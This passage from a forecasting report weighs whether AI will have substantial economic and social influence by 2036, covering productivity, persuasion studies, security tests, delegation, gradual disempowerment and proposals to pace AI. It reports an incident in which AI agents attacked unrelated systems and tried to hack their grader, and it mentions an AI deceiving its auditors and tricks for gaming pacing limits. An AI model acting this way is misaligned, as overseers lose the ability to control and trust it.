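The 1.5 million missing jobs are about 4.5% of the jobs the old trend implies. If output didn't fall as a result, and labour makes up 53.5% of costs as in Acemoglu's calculation, a rough estimate is that these industries would be saving 2.4% of their costs, or nearly 1% of GDP. Acemoglu expects 0.66% from AI over ten years, so if AI had caused even 70% of the shortfall, his ten-year gain would already have arrived. The true saving is probably smaller, since the missing workers are mostly junior and low-paid,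 and output might have been higher with them. Even so, if Acemoglu's forecast is right, AI is very unlikely to have caused the white-collar decline.

### What the data could show by 2030

The three views predict different combinations of results. The thresholds below are rough.

| Measure | AI soon outperforms people | Institutions set the pace | The effect stays small |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity growth (1.8% a year over the last decade) | Above 4% | 2 to 2.5% and rising | Close to 1.8% |
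| Use of AI at work | AI completes whole jobs with little human time | People use AI in a quarter or more of work hours | Use levels off, or saves little time |
| Employment | Experienced office workers lose jobs too | Young people find fewer openings and jobs change gradually | The gap for young workers closes |
| Firms | New firms built around AI take over markets | Firms that reorganise pull ahead of the rest | Heavy users do no better than similar firms |

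Productivity growth is a better guide than GDP growth, because building data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone benefits from the AI inside them. But productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, so one good year would prove little. Three or four years of productivity growth above 4% would be very hard to explain without AI.

Experienced workers are the most important group to watch. If AI replaces only what people learn from books, older staff should keep their jobs and may benefit. If it also replaces judgment built up over a career, employment should start to fall among people in their forties. ADP's records show no sign of that so far.

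If superior AI has existed for a year or two by 2030 and economic figures are still weak, that would count against the idea that such AI overcomes institutional barriers. If it hasn't existed that long, weak figures would show that forecasts of AI's abilities were too early, but not how fast the economy responds to such AI.

Comparisons between firms could distinguish Narayanan and Kapoor's view from Acemoglu's by 2030. National figures may not be enough, because both views allow for little change in total output by then. To compare firms, economists would need to follow similar ones for several years and check whether those that rebuilt their work around AI became more productive than those that only bought subscriptions. A gap that widened each year would suggest that the large gains were coming but delayed, as they were with electric motors. If even the reorganised firms had gained only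 a percent or two, Acemoglu's estimate would look about right.

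## Influence over opinion, security, science and delegated decisions

AI's influence on opinion, security, science and official decisions hardly shows up in GDP, so judging it requires other evidence.

### Persuasion in experiments

The best evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems or human persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

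The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. The AI beat them, and most later returned to practise against it.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
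| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell them apart. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Unrestricted AI averaged 37 claims in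 14 minutes, and a reader who can't check that many isn't well protected against either.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

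### Persuasion outside experiments

People in these studies had agreed to listen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to this chatbot, to an ordinary one, or to an ordinary one followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. On a finer attitude scale the gap was smaller, but the open conversation still had about 11 times the effect.

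A one-point shift could matter if a company produced it across a whole country. Suppose voters are evenly split before a referendum, and a chatbot covertly argues with everyone on one side. A one-point shift among those voters would raise the other side's support by half a point and change the margin by one point. That would decide only a very close vote, and only if nearly every voter used the same chatbot about as much as the participants did.

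Political campaigns have trouble starting conversations with voters. Some tried AI text messages before the 2026 US midterm elections, either to persuade voters or just to hear from more of them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that only 1.7% of the targeted voters in one campaign replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 12.9 points, average agreement among all targeted voters would have risen by just 0.2 points, and most of that would have faded within months.

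Tadepalli concludes that AI persuasion has had no visible effect on real politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of that, and Republicans then did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, because many things move elections and advertisements made with AI still have the limits of advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that live models do better than advertisements once they have someone's attention. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, none of which reached a real audience. But in October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian operation whose claims spread far enough to draw official denials, according to The Record.

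AI is more likely to influence opinion through conversations that people start themselves. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and someone who asks for advice is already paying attention. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of such conversations accumulate over years or fade after each one, as they did in the experiments.

### Security

AI's abilities have grown especially fast in computer security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong defences, and its builders had not planted a way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI reported the first success by any model on an easier test, a small and weakly defended network, as recently as April. A typical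 GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions the public can use. Zorz lists other limits:

- No person or AI responded to the attack while it was under way.
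- One standard protection was off, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

On the other hand, a skilled person guiding the model might do better than the model alone, and AISI didn't measure that.

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own networks first. Whether they benefit as much as attackers depends largely on how quickly they fix those weaknesses. A hospital may need months to approve and install a fix, while a criminal group can act without approval. Slow adoption, which limits AI's influence on output, could therefore increase its influence on security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, so AI is changing what they must prepare for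 even without a major attack.

### Science

In mathematics, AI has had a large influence within a few months. After the Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, discusses the proof in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. These results change what mathematicians have left to work on, although they add almost nothing to GDP.

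Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof, but most sciences have to test ideas by experiment or observation. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of over 2,600 specialised models and a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 45-hour week, that makes room for about 18% more work. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with 25% who said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* also reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory. The time savings in *AI in Science* are the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI, led that study.

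A growing backlog makes the choice of what to test more important, and AI is starting to affect that choice. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked AI to propose a research direction when they were looking for one, but usually asked it only to refine or evaluate a question they already had. They followed up on AI's output after about a third of requests, though they may have checked some of the rest outside the chat.

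People still control laboratory time, the scarcest resource in research. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that when Google's Co-Scientist, a system of AI agents, ranked biomedical hypotheses, experts decided which ones got laboratory time. But if AI proposes and ranks a thousand ideas and an expert looks only at the top ten, the expert has left most of the choice to AI.

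### What people already hand over

Consumers have begun to let AI agents act for them. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. They can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a rival agent, Muse, according to CNA. Agents that pick insurers and banks for millions of households would affect whole markets, and companies would start designing their offers to appeal to agents.

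Programmers delegate more decisions to AI. A person tells a coding agent what a program should do, and the agent makes hundreds of choices about how to build it. Nobody reviews them all, and some affect security or how the program treats its users.

Governments don't need capable AI to delegate serious decisions to software. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software that did little more than arithmetic. It compared people's welfare payments with an average of their annual income and often issued debts without an official checking them. The scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. How much authority an organisation gives up depends on how good the technology is, what the organisation can save and whether anyone will hold it responsible.

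In military use, a person may approve each decision without making it. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024, citing intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. The Israeli military said its systems only assist analysts, who must check targets independently. If the officers' account is right, the software was in practice making many of these decisions. An international rule that required only human approval would allow such 20-second checks.

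### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The more that organisations delegate, the more it matters whether people can take decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, government and culture without any sudden takeover. Their argument depends on four claims:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent.
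2. AI reduces that need.
3. Competition rewards institutions that hand work and decisions to AI.
4. People who lose influence in one area find it harder to keep it in others.

Rulers have reason to keep people reasonably content because institutions need them. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist and soldiers can refuse orders. Pensioners no longer work, but rich democracies still spend heavily on them because they vote and the law protects them. But votes count only while officials, police and soldiers respect the result, and AI could eventually replace many of those people too.

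States that live on oil revenue provide a partial test of whether people keep their influence when their government needs them less, because these states depend less on their citizens' taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that oil didn't make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Being needed probably helps people keep their influence, but strong institutions can also protect it.

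AI is unlikely to reduce governments' need for their citizens across the whole economy by 2036. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect workers to receive 45% of national income in 2050 even if AI progress is rapid, and people whose work AI can't do might gain bargaining power. But a government could become much less dependent on its citizens by replacing only those who could stop it, such as soldiers, police and tax officials. Drones and automated surveillance could do much of their work while nurses and builders were still hard to replace.

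**Competition rewards delegation.** Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier version of this claim by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who add that automated companies would prefer to deal with one another. A firm that kept people in charge would then lose suppliers and customers as well as being slower. Paul Christiano, whom they also cite, worries that the machines would pursue what people can measure, because machine learning is best at achieving that. A company might maximise sales, or a government its approval rating, at the expense of things that are harder to count.

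Narayanan and Kapoor answer that badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. A law requiring human review would also bind every competitor in a country, so obeying it would not put any firm at a disadvantage. These restraints work best where victims can trace the harm and sue, and less well between states, because no court can compel a rival army to slow down.

When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and persuasion, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has less reason to listen to anyone else. Citizens who rely on AI to explain politics may not notice this happening. But keeping influence in one area can also protect people in another. Office workers who lost their jobs would still have votes, and might use them to restrict AI long before their votes stopped mattering. AI could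 help them by reading every bill and tracking every official, provided it served its users.

*Why do we need social singularity?* examines this scenario alongside a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which AI gradually weakens political and economic systems until they collapse. Both scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. That progress is more plausible if institutions ignore people than if they are falling apart, because AI needs working chip factories, power grids and financial markets.

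Organisations seem likely to delegate many more decisions to AI by 2036 if it keeps improving at its present rate, since they already delegate to far weaker tools. People would be permanently disempowered only if AI replaced them in many of the jobs that give them leverage, and voters and courts didn't react in time. Ten years is a short time for that to happen, although armed forces and security services could replace people with AI well before the rest of society does.

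### AI's influence and its owners' power

When a campaign's chatbot changes a voter's mind, the campaign gains the influence. Hackenburg and colleagues think the wider consequences are hard to predict. Persuasive AI could strengthen companies, campaigns and states that are already powerful, because they can most easily get the best systems. If everyone had access to those systems, power might instead go to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

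One way to distinguish AI's influence from its owners' power is to ask who could change the outcome. If a bank's managers can change its lending policy by rewriting the AI's instructions, the AI makes the decisions but the managers keep the power. If they no longer understand the results well enough to know what to rewrite, or the bank can't operate without the system, they have lost some of that power. This can happen even if the AI has no aims of its own. The most worrying case is an AI that pursues aims nobody gave it, for example by persuading its auditors that nothing is wrong.

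Owners could be disempowered too, because competition could push them to stop checking what their AI decides. Reducing either concentrated power or this loss of control can worsen the other. Breaking up a dominant AI company would spread its owners' power, but the new rivals might compete by removing human checks. A single company under strict public control would face less pressure to do so, but whoever controlled it would have enormous power.

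## What could stop or slow the outcome

AI is likely to become much more capable, and organisations already delegate decisions to far weaker software, so AI could have substantial influence by December 2036. This outcome is not inevitable, because several things could plausibly interrupt the process.

A pause in research or a chip shortage would slow AI progress below its late-2026 rate, so the forecast would no longer apply. Even if progress continued at that rate, slow adoption could keep AI's influence small.

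### What the outcome needs

| Condition | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|
| Organisations adopt AI for important work | Yes, for large effects on output and jobs and for most delegated decisions. No for security, because attackers don't wait for institutions |
| AI keeps improving for several more years | Probably, for large economic effects. No for mathematics, where AI already has a large influence |
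| AI becomes good at open-ended work | Only if AI is to outperform people at most work. Otherwise it makes the effects larger and faster |
| AI speeds up its own development | No, it only brings the effects forward |
| Computing power keeps growing at today's rate | No, it only brings the effects forward |
| Robots become cheap and capable | No, but physical work would change much less without them |

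Measures that slow research would therefore mostly delay AI's influence. Restrictions on using AI could prevent some of it altogether.

### Calls to slow down

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government in July for tools to slow AI if necessary. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow down now. Amodei worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

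Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading company with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable.

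Company leaders disagree about whether to coordinate. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis broadly supported Amodei, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said each company should set its own pace. Altman still expects rapid progress, though slower than it could have been.

Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports a six-week delay to the company's next model, about 1% of a decade, and the transfer of over 100 staff to safety work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

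A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much such waits could slow progress. Suppose a company produces a better model every 90 days and does no research during the wait. A 14-day wait would slow its progress by 13%, and a 90-day wait would halve it. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. Only its own promise commits Anthropic to the 14-day wait.

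The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, but doesn't limit the pace of development. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, in Open Magazine, reports that the White House is considering whether to give it legal force.

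California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for AI companies, and people harmed by AI can sue. Neither directly slows research, though the threat of lawsuits may delay some products. Amodei wants the federal government to test frontier models much as it tests aircraft. He also thinks a federal law should leave states free to go further, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

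### The antitrust objection

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down together. If rival car makers agreed to delay better cars, customers could reasonably call it a cartel. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a case filed in September in which chatbot subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

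Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said safety work needn't wait for one. Most antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to private agreements to slow down, but it doesn't prevent a company from slowing down alone, or Congress from requiring every company to do so.

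### Limits on loss or research compute

An agreement to slow down needs something that outsiders can measure. Pachocki proposes common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Companies would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI's behaviour well enough.

Kaplan welcomes the idea but thinks loss alone would be a poor limit, because it ignores reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his example that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Such a limit might also lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give AI unintended goals. He would also track a model's ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research.

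Companies could also manipulate their measured loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Even honest figures can mislead if companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Measuring loss per character would avoid that problem.

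A more lasting difficulty is that researchers could keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the limit, or everyone agreed to lift it, AI could improve very quickly until it had almost caught up with the old trend. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss because a temporary delay gives time to prepare and the rules could improve later.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI research directly. In its example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses much of the rest to serve customers. The company logs every job on its chips and publishes a summary, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen estimate that extra safeguards could keep errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

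Cutting research compute by a factor of 3.3 while keeping labour the same would slow software progress to 58% of its former pace, according to Greenblatt's formula. The plan also limits computing for AI agents that do research, so labour would fall too. If labour fell by the same factor, software progress would slow to 30% of its former pace. Nobody has to follow the plan, though Anthropic has already published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power.

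Smaller developers might escape such limits. backslashN worries that agreements to monitor large computing clusters will miss dangerous training runs if frontier models need only 10²⁶ FLOP. At realistic speeds, 20,000 H100s could do a run of that size in about three months, and buyers added over 600 times the computing power of those chips in 2025. But discovering the training methods takes far more computing than the final run. Monitoring large clusters could therefore slow the leaders for years if their methods didn't leak.

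### International measures and public opinion

Governments have so far agreed on little that would slow AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. At most, the testing might delay some releases.

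Britain wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. It doesn't exist yet, so it binds nobody. If countries turned its principles into law, the human oversight requirement could limit the decisions people delegate to AI more than it slowed AI research, depending on how carefully people had to review each decision.

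In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After the two presidents met in November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement included this. An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict, but it wouldn't slow AI's development. A verified rule on military decisions would directly limit one of the most serious kinds of delegation to AI.

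Most Americans would probably support slower development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Politicians will feel bound by this opinion only if it changes votes, and many voters care more about prices or healthcare. Public opposition could still have large effects locally, where residents can oppose a data centre and unions can refuse to work with AI systems.

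### A fall in investment

Investors could withdraw before any government acts. AI companies have promised to spend far more than they earn, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed. If customers kept buying AI but wouldn't pay enough to cover its costs, lenders would demand higher interest or stop lending.

Improvements in chips would partly offset a fall in spending. If spending on chips halved and then stayed flat, the computing power sold each year would return to its old level in under two years if performance per dollar kept improving 1.49-fold a year, or in a little over two years at the slower rate of 1.36-fold. But the industry would have lost the growth it expected in the meantime, and chip designers might also cut their research.

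A crash in AI investment could slow the development of new models while helping other companies adopt existing ones. Investment in telecommunications collapsed around 2001, after companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed, and many of them went bankrupt. The cables remained, and the share of American adults with broadband at home rose from about 3% in 2000 to about 42% in 2006. AI chips lose value much faster than cables, but bankrupt owners would still rent them out cheaply for a few years. If investors left because AI wasn't useful, however, the crash would be a sign that AI's influence was smaller than expected.

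### Disruption of chips from Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors in Taiwan. A blockade, war or major earthquake there could stop most new supply for years, because TSMC's American factories and its competitors couldn't quickly replace the lost output. Existing chips elsewhere would keep working.

If training compute stopped growing and half of all gains in algorithmic efficiency depended on its growth, AI would improve at about a quarter of its present pace. On the middle path for computing power, it would improve at 63% of its present pace, so a three-year interruption would lose a little over one year of progress at today's rate. That could delay some effects beyond 2036 but wouldn't prevent them all. Governments might also take over scarce chips for their armed forces, so a war over Taiwan could increase military delegation to AI while slowing civilian use.

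### A serious accident

LEAP's expert forecasts imply a roughly 31% chance that AI causes a major disaster by 2035. A disaster's effect on AI would depend on how easily people could trace the harm to a particular system. After two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people, US regulators grounded that model for 20 months, while other airliners kept flying. Regulators could likewise withdraw a single AI model or ban a single use.

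Accidents can also lead governments to give up a whole technology. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors within months and its last three in 2023, although France kept most of its own. Governments would find it harder to give up AI once hospitals, banks and armies relied on it, so an accident in 2028 might slow AI more than the same accident in 2035. A cyberattack could increase the use of AI, because defenders would need it to respond quickly enough. The US government responded to the safety failures of 2026 with a voluntary accord, which suggests that only much greater harm would lead to strict regulation.

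### Whether competition makes restraint impossible

Some AI competitors might prefer to slow down as long as their rivals did too. They would need proof that nobody was cheating, which Amodei's evaluators and Dean and Larsen's audits are meant to provide. If every competitor would rather race whatever the others do, then anyone who holds back will lose to someone who doesn't, as people who think AI's rise is inevitable often argue. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He doesn't trust companies to regulate themselves, and observes that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning.

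Countries have slowed valuable technologies before. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. Accidents and public opposition contributed, but so did high costs, and American orders had slumped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. France and later China built many reactors anyway. A useful technology can therefore stall in much of the world without a global ban.

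Restraint over human cloning has been more complete. In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and in 2018 Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys. Yet no cloned human baby has been confirmed. Many countries ban the practice, and few people want it enough to risk failed pregnancies and sick children. No country would fall behind economically or militarily by giving it up, so the case is weak evidence that countries would hold back a technology with AI's rewards.

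Supersonic airliners were fast but expensive and noisy. The US Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and regulators banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973. The British-French Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service. Air forces kept flying supersonic jets because speed mattered more to them than cost or noise. AI could follow a similar pattern if governments restricted it in public life but kept using it for defence.

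Restraint has often failed where military advantage was at stake and nobody could check compliance. Many countries agreed in 1899 not to use shells that spread poison gas, but both sides used gas on a large scale in the First World War. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme.

These cases show that restraint is possible despite competition. But AI is more profitable than supersonic flight and more useful to armies than cloning, and its software is easy to copy. AI's dependence on a few chip makers is the main reason to think governments could control it. A slower pace and bans on particular uses are more likely than a worldwide halt lasting until 2036.

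### A probability tree

A simple calculation shows how the conditions combine. The numbers here are only illustrations. Suppose there is a 70% chance that progress lasts long enough, a 60% chance that AI becomes good at open-ended work, and a 50% chance that institutions adopt it in time. If these were independent, the chance of all three would be

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 21%

The three conditions, continued progress, mastery of open-ended work and adoption by institutions, probably aren't independent. Continued progress makes it more likely that AI will master open-ended work, and AI that can do such work could help institutions adopt it. Suppose the chance of mastering open-ended work is 75% if progress lasts and 25% if it doesn't. Suppose also that the chance of adoption is 70% if both earlier conditions hold, 40% if progress lasts without open-ended ability, and about 21% if progress stops.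 The overall chances are still 70% for continued progress, 60% for open-ended work and 50% for adoption, but the chance of all three is 37%, compared with 21% if they were independent.

Meeting the first two conditions could also make adoption less likely. If very capable AI alarmed voters so much that adoption had only a 35% chance once those conditions were met, and the first two were independent of each other, the chance of all three would fall to 15%.

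AI could also have large influence without mastering open-ended work, for example by doing most programming and much routine accounting. In that case, the second condition no longer belongs in the calculation. The last row of the table adds a 40% chance that AI has large effects in a single field, such as security or science, if it doesn't gain influence through general adoption.

| What counts as substantial influence | Independent conditions | Positively correlated conditions |
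|---|---|---|
| Progress lasts, and institutions adopt AI that can do open-ended work | 21% | 37% |
| Progress lasts, and institutions adopt AI whether or not it can do open-ended work | 35% | 44% |
| The same, or large effects in a single field | 61% | 66% |

With these numbers, the answer depends more on the definition of influence than on the correlation. Substantial influence by 2036 would be unlikely if it requires AI to do open-ended work throughout the economy, but more likely than not if transforming computer security is enough.
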